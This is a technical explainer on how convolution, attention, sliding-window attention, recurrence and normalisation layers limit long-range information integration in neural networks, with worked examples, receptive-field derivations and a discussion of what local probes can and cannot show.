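# How Architecture Limits Long-Range Information Integration in Neural Networks

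## Convolution, attention and what a local probe reads

A neural network that processes an image, a game board or a text usually keeps a separate list of numbers for each part of its input, and its architecture determines which of those lists can affect one another. In a convolutional network, long the standard design in computer vision, each layer passes information only between neighbouring parts. In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, a single layer can pass information between any two parts. This matters because many properties depend jointly on parts that are far apart, such as whether the last clause of a contract contradicts the first, or whether a line in a drawing is unbroken. Integration means computing such a property, which can't be determined from any single part. An architecture can make integration impossible, and even when it allows integration,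 training may not produce it. Inspecting only one place inside a running network can also miss the result, because it may be somewhere else in the network.

Each list of numbers is a vector that belongs to a position, such as a token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, a patch of pixels in an image, or a square on a board. After layer $\ell$, a network with $n$ positions has the vectors $h_1^{(\ell)},\dots,h_n^{(\ell)}$, whose entries are the activations. In Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, each vector has 4,096 entries. Convolutional networks can be described the same way if all the channels at one location are treated as the vector. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) uses this convention to compare convolutional networks with vision transformers.

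Some operations in a layer change each vector on its own. For example, the feed-forward part of a transformer layer processes every position separately and identically, as described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer. However many such operations are stacked, each position's output depends only on that position's input. Information moves between positions only through mixing operations, the most important of which are convolution and attention.

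### One convolution and one attention layer, worked through

A one-dimensional convolution computes each output from a window of inputs:

$$y_i = b + \sum_{j=-r}^{r} w_j\,x_{i+j}$$

The layer uses the same $2r+1$ weights at every position, and $2r+1$ is called the kernel size. When the inputs are vectors, each $w_j$ is a matrix. Inputs beyond the edge count as zero, which is called padding. With a stride of 2, the layer computes only every second output. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) uses the kernel sizes and strides to derive how much of the input a stack of layers can cover.

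This example uses the five-position input $(1,0,0,0,2)$, a kernel of size 3 with all weights equal to 1, and $b=0$. To keep the sums easy, it leaves out the nonlinear function that real networks put between layers.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| After one convolution | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| After two convolutions | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

After one layer, position 3 still holds 0 because its window covers only positions 2 to 4. After two layers, it holds 3, which includes contributions from both ends. Position 5 can't affect position 1 until the fourth layer.

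Attention replaces the fixed window with weights that the network computes from the input itself. Each position turns its vector into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ by learned linear maps, and the output at position $i$ is a weighted average of all the values:

$$y_i=\sum_{j} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the queries and keys. The fraction is the softmax function, so the weights are positive and sum to one. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) usefully describes the operation as all-to-all message passing on a set of vectors.

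On the same five positions, let $d=1$, let the keys and values equal the inputs, and let position 3 have the query 1. Its scores are then $1,0,0,0,2$, and their exponentials are 2.72, 1, 1, 1 and 7.39, which sum to 13.11. The weights are 0.21, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.56, so after one layer the output at the middle position combines the inputs from both ends, $0.21\times1+0.56\times2\approx1.33$.

The distance between positions does not affect this result. If the contents of positions 2 and 5 were swapped, position 3 would still get 1.33, which is why Vaswani and colleagues add a code for each position to the input vectors. They also acknowledge that averaging blurs the information a position receives. To counter this, they run several attention operations, called heads, in parallel (eight in the original model), each with its own queries, keys and values. The amount of computation grows with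 the square of the number of positions because every pair needs a score.

### Causal masks, residual connections and fixed-size states

Language models that generate text from left to right add a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax so that its weight becomes zero. In the example, position 3 keeps only the scores $1,0,0$, and its output falls to 0.58. Information from position 5 cannot reach position 3 through any number of layers, so a property that depends on both the first and last tokens can appear only at the last position.

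A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes $x+r(x)$ instead of $r(x)$. The vector at each position therefore carries its earlier content forward, plus anything mixed in from other positions. The residual connection itself lets information skip layers but does not move it between positions.

Recurrent networks read the input in order and compute each state from the previous state and the current input, $s_t=f(s_{t-1},x_t)$. State-space models do the same with an update that is linear in the state, $s_t=As_{t-1}+Bx_t$. The state is the same size after ten tokens as after a hundred thousand, so the network must compress or drop what it has read, whereas attention can go back to every earlier position. If the state were a single running sum, it would be 3 at the end of the five-position example, and it would still be 3 if the 2 had come first and the 1 last.

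### What a probe measures

To find out what a layer holds, researchers train a second, much smaller model on its activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed a linear classifier for the purpose,

$$\hat{y}=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b),$$

and fitted $W$ and $b$ to labelled examples while leaving the network itself untouched. They compare such probes to thermometers. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into classes, the error of their probes fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the sixteenth.

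The later blocks changed the form of the information about the photograph but did not add to it. By the data-processing inequality, a layer cannot contain anything about the input that the layer before it lacked. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with the raw bytes of a lion photograph, which contain everything the photograph does, but a person reading them could not easily recognize the lion. A linear probe measures how much of the information is in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

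A local probe is the same kind of classifier trained on one position or a small patch of positions. In a language model, that position might be the last token, as in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026). Alain and Bengio pooled each ResNet-50 channel over the whole image, so their figures describe layers rather than single positions. The data-processing inequality no longer gives a ceiling for a local probe, because it applies to a whole layer, and one position can gain information from others as the layers mix them. Position 3 in the table, for example, started with no information about either end. When a local probe improves with depth, the information may have just arrived at that position, or it may have been there all along and changed form.

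A high score shows that a classifier of this kind can predict the property from these activations, on inputs like the test inputs. The score needs a baseline, because Alain and Bengio found that in a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random, untrained weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. The probe may also have memorised its training data. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a control by Hewitt and Liang, who retrain the probe on random labels and subtract that score from the real one. The difference tends to be larger for linear probes than for nonlinear ones. A low score may mean that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to extract it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

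None of these controls shows that the network uses what the probe finds. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a vision transformer that counts black shapes and collects its answer in a CLS token, an extra position with no image patch of its own. They ran the network on an image with two objects, A and B, and on the same image without B, then copied the vector at A's position from one run into the other at a chosen layer. In the middle layers, copying A's vector from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, although A was present in both images. The vector had evidently taken in information about the rest of the image, yet linear probes at that position recovered the count poorly. In the final layers, probes on object positions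 exceeded 90% accuracy, but copying those vectors did not change the answer. The architecture partly explains the final-layer result, because the classifier takes only the CLS vector as input and ignores whatever the last layer writes at other positions. The pattern held across 20 image pairs, all tested on one trained network.

Fitting the probe badly can produce the same gap. Vilhelmsson Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, decoded people's birth years from Llama-2-7B at the last token of each name. Along each principal direction of the activations, a least-squares probe assigns the weight

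$$w=\frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n},$$

where cov is the direction's covariance with the birth year, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $n$ the number of examples and $\lambda$ the strength of a penalty on large weights. With $\lambda=0$, a direction that hardly varies gets an enormous weight for a chance correlation. The unpenalised probe had the lowest error on the data used to fit it (0.07, against 0.25 for a penalised one). But when the experimenters replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another's, the model's predicted decade ended up as far from the target as with no intervention at all, an error of 13.7. The penalised probe's direction brought that down to 7.1. New data would have exposed the bad probe here, since its error rose to 0.38. In a small transformer trained on an artificial process, new data did not help: the unpenalised probe still predicted better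 than the penalised one by a factor of ten, and its direction still had virtually no effect on the output.

It is less clear how wide the gap is in ordinary use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Gemma-2-9B, another language model, into about 16,000 learned features. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with a truth probe were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. In the case with the largest effect, removing features from this overlap changed 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe. When the researchers ranked the features on half the data and tested on the other half, the figures were 12% and 8.5%, compared with 1% for random features. Many of the features aligned with the probe therefore had some influence on the answer.

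### Four questions about one board

Suppose a board has some filled squares, two of which are marked, and the task is to decide whether a chain of adjacent filled squares joins the marked pair. Neither marked square alone gives enough information to decide, and one gap anywhere along the chain reverses the answer. *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (Linsley, Kim et al., 2018) presents an image version called Pathfinder, in which a network must decide whether a curved, dashed path connects two circles. People find this easy, but convolutional networks lost accuracy sharply as the paths grew longer.

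A failure on this task can have several causes. One can ask of any position in the network:

- Reach: can information about the relevant squares get to this position at all?
- Strength: does it arrive in an appreciable amount?
- Combination: does the network compute the right thing from it?
- Readout: can a probe at this position recover the result?

*Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (2026) describes a maze network on a 30-by-30 grid that mixes information between cells only through a 3-by-3 convolution, applied eight times per pass. Each application extends a cell's reach by one cell, so in one pass a cell can receive information from at most eight cells away. Information from farther away has to arrive in later passes, through a memory that the network carries from one pass to the next. Training cannot make a single pass connect marked squares that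 are twenty cells apart.

An input can be within a network's reach and still have little influence on the output. Suppose the three-position convolution has weights of one third each and is applied to a long row. After four layers, a position depends on its own input with weight 19/81 and on the input four places away with weight 1/81. After ten layers, the farthest input within reach has a weight of 1/59,049. Attention can also spread influence thinly, because the softmax weights sum to one. A head that weights 10,000 tokens equally gives each a weight of one ten-thousandth.

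A network's output can depend strongly on distant inputs without combining them correctly. In the table, both ends affect position 3 after two convolutions, but the input $(3,0,0,0,0)$ would have put the same 3 there, so we can't determine from that value whether one end is occupied or both. A network on the board might respond to every filled square but only count them, and it would then call two dense, separate clusters joined. Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether a network failed to reach distant inputs or failed to combine them. The recurrent network of Linsley and colleagues needed four, six and eight steps for paths of 6, 9 and 14 dashes, but extra steps both let information travel farther and leave more time to trace the path. Connectedness has the advantage that there are also proofs of what some simple networks can compute.

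Finally, the network may compute the right answer but store it at a position the probe does not read. Raghu and colleagues trained one vision transformer to classify from a CLS token and another to classify from the average of all positions, with the same settings apart from the initial learning rate. They fitted a separate linear probe to each position. In the upper layers of the CLS network, probes on ordinary image positions identified the picture's class poorly. In the averaging network, a single position did about as well as all of them pooled. Both networks can connect any two patches in one layer, so mixing does not explain the difference. They differed in where training had required the answer to appear. For the same reason, a probe at a marked square on the board could fail even in a network that solves every puzzle.

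A local probe can also succeed where no integration has happened. Suppose boards with a joined pair have more filled squares on average. A probe in a corner will then beat chance by detecting how full the corner is, even at a layer too early for information from either marked square to have reached it. Pathfinder's design makes such shortcuts harder because every image contains two long paths, and the label depends only on whether the circles sit at the two ends of one path or at one end of each. The equivalent test for a probe on the board uses pairs of boards that are identical in the patch under the probe and differ elsewhere. If the probe can tell the two boards apart, mixing must have carried information to it from outside the patch.

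## Computing how far information can travel

The receptive field of a position is the set of inputs that can influence it. This set can be worked out by arithmetic from the kernel sizes, strides and attention windows. Calculating how strongly each input influences the position is much harder, and most of what researchers have derived holds for networks with equal or random weights.

### Receptive fields of stacked convolutions

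It is easiest to work backwards from one output. Suppose that output depends on $r_l$ neighbouring positions of layer $l$, and that layer $l$ has kernel size $k_l$ and stride $s_l$. The windows of those positions start $s_l$ apart, so the last window starts $(r_l-1)s_l$ positions after the first, and it covers $k_l$ positions itself. The output therefore depends on

$$r_{l-1}=(r_l-1)\,s_l+k_l$$

positions of the layer before. Starting from a single output and going back through all $L$ layers to the input, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* arrives at

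$$r=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i .$$

Each layer adds $k_l-1$ steps, and the length of each step in the original input is the product of the earlier layers' strides. For images, the formula applies to height and width separately.

Five convolutional layers with kernel size 3 and stride 1 cover $1+5\times2=11$ positions. If every layer has a stride of 2, the step length doubles with each layer and the stack covers $1+2(1+2+4+8+16)=63$. Dilated convolution also covers 63 positions by leaving gaps between the inputs to a kernel. A kernel of size $k$ with dilation $\alpha$ spans $\alpha(k-1)+1$ positions, so dilations of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 give the same sum. The strided stack ends with one output for every 32 inputs, while the dilated stack has to compute an output for every input.

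Real convolutional networks get most of their reach from strides. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has thirteen convolutions of size 3, which alone would cover only 27 pixels. Five pooling layers, each halving the resolution, increase this to 212. The same article lists 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2, and in most of the newer networks the receptive field covers the whole image. Accuracy on ImageNet, the standard image classification benchmark, rose roughly with the logarithm of the receptive field, but the networks also differed in depth, width and many other ways.

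A residual connection does not extend the receptive field, because the longest route through the network determines the field's size. The formula assumes that every layer acts locally, so it misses other routes between positions, such as those created by some kinds of normalisation.

### Layers needed to join two ends

For an input of length $n$, the formula gives the number of layers needed for some position to depend on both ends. The convolutions in this table have kernel size 3, and the dilation doubles with each layer.

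| Input length | Convolution | Dilated convolution | Recurrence | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 6 | 1 (99 updates) | 1 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 9 | 1 (999 updates) | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 19 | 1 (999,999 updates) | 1 |

In the convolutional networks, the middle position is the first to receive information from both ends of the input. If the answer has to appear at one end, the network needs 999 plain layers or 10 dilated ones for an input of length 1,000.

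Counting layers makes a recurrent network look better at carrying information over long distances than it is, because information from the first of $n$ inputs must pass through $n-1$ updates of a fixed-size state to reach the last. Attention avoids these sequential updates, but without a causal mask it needs a trillion scores per head for a million positions.

### Why influence concentrates in the middle

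An input at the edge of a receptive field has a single path to the output, while an input near the centre has many. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out what follows from this. They define the effective receptive field as the inputs with a non-negligible effect on an output, and they measure the effect of input $x_i$ by the gradient $\partial y_0/\partial x_i$. To compute it, they set the gradient to 1 at one output and 0 at all the others, then propagate it back to the input. (The term is not uniform in the literature. Le and Borji, in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017), use "effective receptive field" for everything that can possibly influence the output.)

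Luo and colleagues begin with a stack of convolutions that have stride 1, equal weights and no nonlinearity. Each step back through a layer convolves the gradient with the kernel once more. For kernel size 3, the first three steps give

$$1\;\;1\;\;1$$
$$1\;\;2\;\;3\;\;2\;\;1$$
$$1\;\;3\;\;6\;\;7\;\;6\;\;3\;\;1$$

Each entry is the number of paths from that input to the output. Dividing the $n$-th row by $3^n$ gives the probability distribution of a random walk's position after $n$ independent steps of $-1$, $0$ or $+1$, each with probability one third. The walk reaches an edge of the receptive field only if all $n$ steps are $-1$ or all are $+1$. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many such steps is approximately Gaussian, which gives the profile its bell shape.

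The width follows from the same picture. Variances of independent steps add, and one step that is uniform over $k$ positions has variance $(k^2-1)/12$, so after $n$ layers the standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}},$$

or $\sqrt{2n/3}$ for kernel size 3.

| Layers | Receptive field | Standard deviation | Share of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 20 | 41 | 3.7 | 9% |
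| 80 | 161 | 7.3 | 4.5% |
| 320 | 641 | 14.6 | 2.3% |

Making the network four times as deep roughly quadruples the receptive field but only doubles the standard deviation, so the share of the field that holds most of the weight falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. About 95% of the weight lies within two standard deviations of the centre, which covers the middle 15 of 41 positions at 20 layers and the middle 29 of 161 at 80. In an image, the weight spreads this way both horizontally and vertically, and the corresponding squares cover 13% and 3% of the receptive field's area.

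The standard deviation grows in proportion to the kernel size but only with the square root of the depth. A single layer with a size-41 kernel covers the same 41 positions as the 20-layer stack, with a standard deviation of 11.8. Larger kernels therefore widen the profile more directly than added depth does, although *ShiftwiseConv* (2024) reports that accuracy gains diminish as kernels grow.

### What the derivation assumes

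The random-walk argument requires weights that are positive and the same in every layer. Weights within a layer can differ, since this gives the steps unequal probabilities. Real kernels also have negative weights, and Luo and colleagues leave a general treatment of those to future work.

They do cover random weights with mean zero, which is how training usually starts. The average gradient is then zero everywhere, but its variance across random draws of the weights has the Gaussian profile. The typical size of the gradient is the square root of that variance, so it is also Gaussian but wider by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Its width is about 5.2 positions at 20 layers and still grows with the square root of depth.

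For ReLU, a common nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero, the derivation relies on the assumption that which values are zeroed is independent of the weights. The convergence to a Gaussian also describes only the overall shape, so the influence of any single input, particularly one far out in the tail, can differ from the curve. In artificial networks with 3-by-3 kernels, the measured width grew as depth to the power 0.56, compared with a predicted 0.5, and its share of the receptive field fell as depth to the power $-0.43$, compared with a predicted $-0.5$.

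Skip connections make the profile narrower. The supplement to the paper, *Supplementary Material for Understanding the Effective Receptive Field* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016), points out that a network of $D$ residual blocks contains $2^D$ paths, since a path can go through each block or around it. Most paths go through about half the blocks, so the typical path's profile is $1/\sqrt2$ as wide as the longest path's. The supplement gives no formula for the whole mixture of paths. In *TransNeXt*, Shi (2024) similarly concludes that if deep residual networks behave like collections of shallower ones, stacked local layers in vision transformers may exchange less information than one would expect from their number.

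Subsampling has the opposite effect. The supplement treats it as equivalent to dilating all the later convolutions, and notes that many more layers are then needed before the Gaussian shape appears. If the dilation doubles at every layer, the share stops shrinking. With equal weights, the five dilated layers from the earlier example have a standard deviation of 15.1 across 63 positions, or 24%. This figure stays close to 24% at any depth because the last few layers contribute nearly all of the variance.

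Training also widens the profile. Luo and colleagues trained a residual network with four subsampling steps to label street scenes. Its receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but its effective field had a diameter of 100 pixels before training and about 150 afterwards. Even after training, most of the image area had little influence.

They also tried to widen the profile at initialization by giving the outer weights of each kernel a larger scale. In the extreme case, all the weight sits at the two ends of the kernel, and the standard deviation for size 3 rises from $\sqrt{2n/3}$ to $\sqrt n$, so it still grows with the square root of $n$. Training sped up by 30% in a few runs, but the benefit was inconsistent.

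A trained network doesn't have to follow this Gaussian. A kernel with weights $(1,0,0)$ shifts its input by one position, so 20 such layers deliver an input from exactly 20 positions away at full strength. This agrees with the derivation, since a step that always goes the same way has no variance. The Gaussian describes where influence lies when the kernels haven't been trained to send information in a particular direction, and it doesn't limit what they can learn.

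### Stacked sliding windows

Sliding-window attention lets each position attend only to the latest $W$ positions, itself included, which keeps the cost proportional to the length of the text. One layer carries information forward by at most $W-1$ positions. The vectors it reads already contain what earlier layers brought in, so after $L$ layers a position can depend on inputs up to

$$L(W-1)$$

positions back. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, derive this bound, and *LT2* (2026), a paper on transformers that run the same layers several times, proves it by induction. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) rounds it to $LW$. With 32 layers and a window of 1,000 tokens, it comes to 31,968 tokens. The result is exact, but it concerns only what is possible.

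In 2025 Guangxuan Xiao argued that the effective reach is far shorter. *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, the summary on the website of his laboratory, MIT HAN Lab, puts it on the order of one window, regardless of depth. The blog post *what i've been reading* (2025) explains the argument step by step, and *LT2* gives much the same argument in formulas.

If every position in the window gets the same attention weight, $1/W$, and residual connections are left out, influence spreads by repeated averaging, exactly as in a convolution with kernel size $W$. After $L$ layers, the standard deviation of this spread is about $0.29\,W\sqrt L$. Counting two standard deviations as the effective range gives about $0.58\,W\sqrt L$.

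Given the assumption, the standard deviation is right, but it measures the spread around the curve's centre, not the distance information travels. An ordinary convolution covers positions on both sides of the output, so its bell curve is centred there. A causal window covers only the current and earlier positions, so each layer moves the centre back by $(W-1)/2$ on average. With 32 layers and a window of 1,000, the curve is centred 15,984 tokens back and has a standard deviation of about 1,630. Such a model would draw mostly on text from around 16,000 tokens ago and hardly at all on the current sentence. Theories of full causal attention without residual connections have a comparable problem. They predict that attention, accumulated over many layers, collapses onto the first token, but *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) notes that this doesn't happen in deep trained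 models.

The case for a short reach therefore rests on the residual connections. Xiao models each layer as a weighted average,

$$h^{(\ell)}=\alpha\,h^{(\ell-1)}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Attn}(h^{(\ell-1)}),$$

where *LT2* calls values of $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.99 typical of trained models. Information from $d$ tokens away needs at least $d/W$ attention steps, and each step multiplies it by $1-\alpha$. This gives the bound

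$$P(d)\le C\,(1-\alpha)^{d/W}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 1%, with $C=1$, gives a range of about $1.5\,W$ for $\alpha=0.95$ and $2\,W$ for $\alpha=0.9$. The number of layers does not appear in the formula, which is the basis for the claim that depth makes no difference.

The trouble is in $C$. A signal that needs two attention steps in a 32-layer network can take them in any of 496 pairs of layers, and the contributions of all these routes add up. The number of routes grows with depth, so $C$ has to grow too. Within the same model, the average distance from which influence comes is

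$$\frac{L(1-\alpha)(W-1)}{2},$$

which is proportional to depth. For $\alpha=0.95$, this is 0.8 windows at 32 layers and 2.5 windows at 100. The share of influence from beyond $1.5\,W$ rises from about 17% to about 77%.

At 32 layers, less than 1% of the influence comes from more than three windows away, although the nominal reach is nearly 32 windows. Xiao's practical conclusion therefore holds at ordinary depths for this value of $\alpha$, but the claim that extra layers never help is incorrect. Later papers are also inconsistent on this point. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) cites Xiao for the claim that reach grows sublinearly with depth, rather than not at all, and *SoLA-Vision* (2026) makes a similar claim about stacks of linear attention in image models.

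The numbers also depend heavily on $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.5$ and 32 layers, the average distance is 8 windows, which exceeds the 6.6-window limit from Xiao's formula. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* reports that earlier models of this type either left out the residual path or fixed its weight at one half. Its model lets the weight adapt, and across 30 model-dataset combinations it matched the measured influence of tokens more closely than the model in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu et al., 2025), which sums influence over all the paths that an attention mask permits.

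The assumption of equal attention is probably the weakest part. A trained head can put nearly all its weight on one token at the far end of its window, and several such heads in successive layers could pass information along with little dilution. DeLise and Cromelin tested five language models by discarding all cached keys and values except those of the latest 512 tokens, then asking for a code word that had appeared just before those tokens. With the code ten tokens outside the final window, Muse Glimmer picked it from four candidates 96% of the time and Mistral 7B 89%, while two Qwen2.5 models did little better than guessing. Information can therefore outlast its window in some models. But the code was never more than about 1.5 windows back in these tests, so the results don't show whether information can travel much farther than Xiao's estimate.

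Changing which positions a window includes extends the reach more reliably. *LT2* describes PowerAttention, a pattern in which each position also attends to the tokens 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places back. The possible reach then grows exponentially with depth, as it does with doubling dilations, for a modest increase in computation per layer.

### Influence that follows content

Convolutions and fixed windows use the same connections for every input. Graph convolution is the general case, in which each node of a graph mixes its vector with those of the nodes connected to it. If the matrix $A$ holds the connection weights and each row sums to one, $L$ layers without a nonlinearity multiply the input by $A^L$. Nicolicioiu and Duta show in *Effective Receptive Field of Graph Neural Networks* that the influence of node $i$ on node $p$ is proportional to $(A^L)_{pi}$, which is the probability that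 a random walk of $L$ steps from $p$ ends at $i$. On a row of positions where each is connected to itself and its two neighbours, these probabilities again form a bell curve. Adding an edge between two distant nodes makes them neighbours, but the designer has to know in advance which edge to add.

Attention works differently, as a simplified case makes clear. Nicolicioiu and Duta drop the softmax and, for part of the analysis, give each position a single number $x_j$ with mean zero. The output at position $p$ is then

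$$y_p=w\,x_p\sum_j x_j^2,$$

where $w$ is the product of the query, key and value weights. The derivative with respect to another position's input is $2w\,x_p x_i$, and its average over inputs is $2w\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_p,x_i)$. Distance does not appear in this expression. A far-away position whose content tends to vary with that of $p$ has more influence on average than an unrelated neighbour.

The position's own input is a special case, with an average influence of $(n+2)\,w\,\mathrm{Var}(x_p)$. On a 14-by-14 grid of image patches, that is 99 times the influence of another position, even if the two are perfectly correlated. This ratio can't be assumed to hold for ordinary transformers, because the softmax keeps the attention weights from growing with $n$. The dependence on content is more likely to hold, since a transformer also computes its weights from queries and keys. Nicolicioiu and Duta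 tested the dependence on content using synthetic data with known correlations. The measured influence followed those correlations in their attention network and followed the edges in the graph network.

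## Routes that receptive-field calculations miss

The receptive-field formula accounts only for kernels, strides and dilations. Most convolutional networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations to keep training stable, and some of these layers connect every position to every other in one step. Padding at the edges and pooling over the whole input also bring in information that the formula leaves out.

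### How normalisation connects positions

A normalisation layer subtracts a mean $\mu$ from each activation and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z_t=\gamma\,\frac{x_t-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. If the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ over all positions of the current input, a change at any position alters both statistics, and through them the output everywhere.

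The five-position input $(1,0,0,0,2)$ has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8. With $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, the normalization layer turns it into $(0.5,-0.75,-0.75,-0.75,1.75)$. Changing the last input to 0 lowers the mean to 0.2 and the standard deviation to 0.4, which raises the first output from 0.5 to 2. One normalization layer therefore carries information from position 5 to position 1, while the three-position convolution needed four layers to do so.

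Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, derives the strength of this influence. If $S$ is the set of activations that share the same statistics, $|S|$ their number and $\hat x$ a normalised activation, then

$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_s}=\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\left[\delta_{ts}-\frac{1+\hat x_t\hat x_s}{|S|}\right],$$

where $\delta_{ts}$ is 1 if $t=s$ and 0 otherwise. For the output at position 3 in the example, the derivative with respect to its own input is 0.86. The derivatives with respect to the other four inputs are $-0.16$, $-0.39$, $-0.39$ and $0.08$, which sum to $-0.86$.

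Each of the other terms shrinks as $1/|S|$. In Tian's main networks, a statistic covers 8 channels and 4,096 positions, so a typical term is about 0.00003 times the direct one. But the sum of these terms does not shrink, because it is exactly minus the direct term. Adding the same amount to every input raises the mean by that amount and leaves every output unchanged, so the derivatives of any one output with respect to the inputs must sum to zero.

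This total matters only when many inputs change together. If they vary independently, their effects largely cancel, and the combined effect is roughly $1/\sqrt{|S|}$ of the direct one, or 1/181 in Tian's networks. Pooled normalisation is therefore good at carrying information that many positions share, but poor at carrying a single distant detail unless the network makes that activation large enough to move the statistics by itself.

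This route is easy to overlook because gradient maps, the usual way of measuring an effective receptive field, show one input at a time. Buglakova, Archit and colleagues (2025), in *Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization*, encountered the problem while processing microscope images too large to fit in memory. They cut each image into overlapping tiles, labelled every pixel with a U-Net (a convolutional network that shrinks the image and enlarges it again), and discarded the margins where the receptive field extended past the tile. When the network computed its normalisation statistics over each tile, the theoretical receptive field became the whole tile, but the gradient map looked the same. Overlapping tiles then gave different boundaries for the same cells or nuclei. The typical mismatch was 0.05 to 0.16, depending on the dataset, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no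 overlap). When the network used constants stored from training instead of each tile's own statistics, the predictions matched exactly.

### Which normalisation layers do this

Under Tian's criterion, a layer opens a route between positions if, at inference, it computes its statistics along the sequence from the current input.

| Layer | Statistics at inference | Connects positions? |
|---|---|---|
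| InstanceNorm | One channel, all positions | Yes |
| GroupNorm | A group of channels, all positions | Yes |
| BatchNorm at evaluation | Averages stored during training | No |
| Per-token LayerNorm | All channels, one position | No |

BatchNorm computes its statistics from the current batch during training, but at inference it uses stored averages, which the current input cannot change. The LayerNorm in transformers normalizes each token separately, so in a language model it carries no information between positions.

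Normalisation layers with the same name can differ in whether they carry information across positions. In convolutional networks, LayerNorm often averages over space as well as channels, as *High-Fidelity Generative Image Compression* (2020) points out. The compression network in that paper normalises each position separately, because its designers suspected that averaging over the image was causing failures on new images. *Local Context Normalization* (2019) computes the statistics over a window around each position, which extends the reach only by the size of the window. Changing one setting also lets InstanceNorm use stored averages instead of computing them from the current input. When Tian checked the released code of thirteen sequence-labelling models, only two met the criterion. For one of the others, the paper described a normalisation layer that the code never applied.

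### How much a pooled summary is worth

Tian measured the value of this route on artificial sequences of 4,096 positions. Each position has a hidden label, A or B, and a noisy reading of it, and the network must recover every label. If $R$ neighbouring positions share a label, the best possible accuracy from their readings is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt R\,\delta}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\delta=0.08$ is the distance between the average readings for A and B. One reading gives an accuracy of 0.516, and nine give 0.548.

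At the lowest switch rate, where the label changed 0.09 times per sequence on average, the best possible accuracy from all 4,096 readings was 0.976. A network whose convolutions reach only 9 positions, but whose normalisation pools over the whole sequence, achieved 0.967. When Tian computed the normalisation statistics separately at each position and kept everything else the same, accuracy fell to 0.547, almost exactly the best possible from nine readings.

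This setting suits pooled normalisation unusually well. The label switches an average of 0.09 times per sequence, so about nine in ten sequences have the same label throughout, and the task is mostly to average 4,096 readings of one label. A predictor given only the share of each label in a sequence would also score 0.976.

With more switches, that share becomes less informative. Let $n$ be the expected number of switches and $\bar\pi$ the share of positions labelled A. For $n$ of about 3 or more, $\bar\pi$ is roughly normal with variance $1/(4n)$, and guessing the majority label everywhere beats chance by

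$$\mathbb{E}\left|\bar\pi-\tfrac12\right|\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}.$$

At 9.9 switches, the formula gives 0.127 and the exact value is 0.129. Tian's networks followed the same trend. The table lists the accuracy gained by enlarging the receptive field from 9 to 2,049 positions, first with pooled statistics and then with statistics from single positions.

| Switches per sequence | Gain, pooled statistics | Gain, per-position statistics |
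|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.006 | 0.389 |
| 0.99 | 0.079 | 0.335 |
| 2.98 | 0.125 | 0.263 |
| 9.89 | 0.109 | 0.154 |
| 19.87 | 0.086 | 0.102 |

When labels rarely switch, the larger receptive field adds almost nothing beyond the pooled summary. At about 20 switches per sequence, the two columns nearly agree, and the receptive field again describes the context the network uses fairly well.

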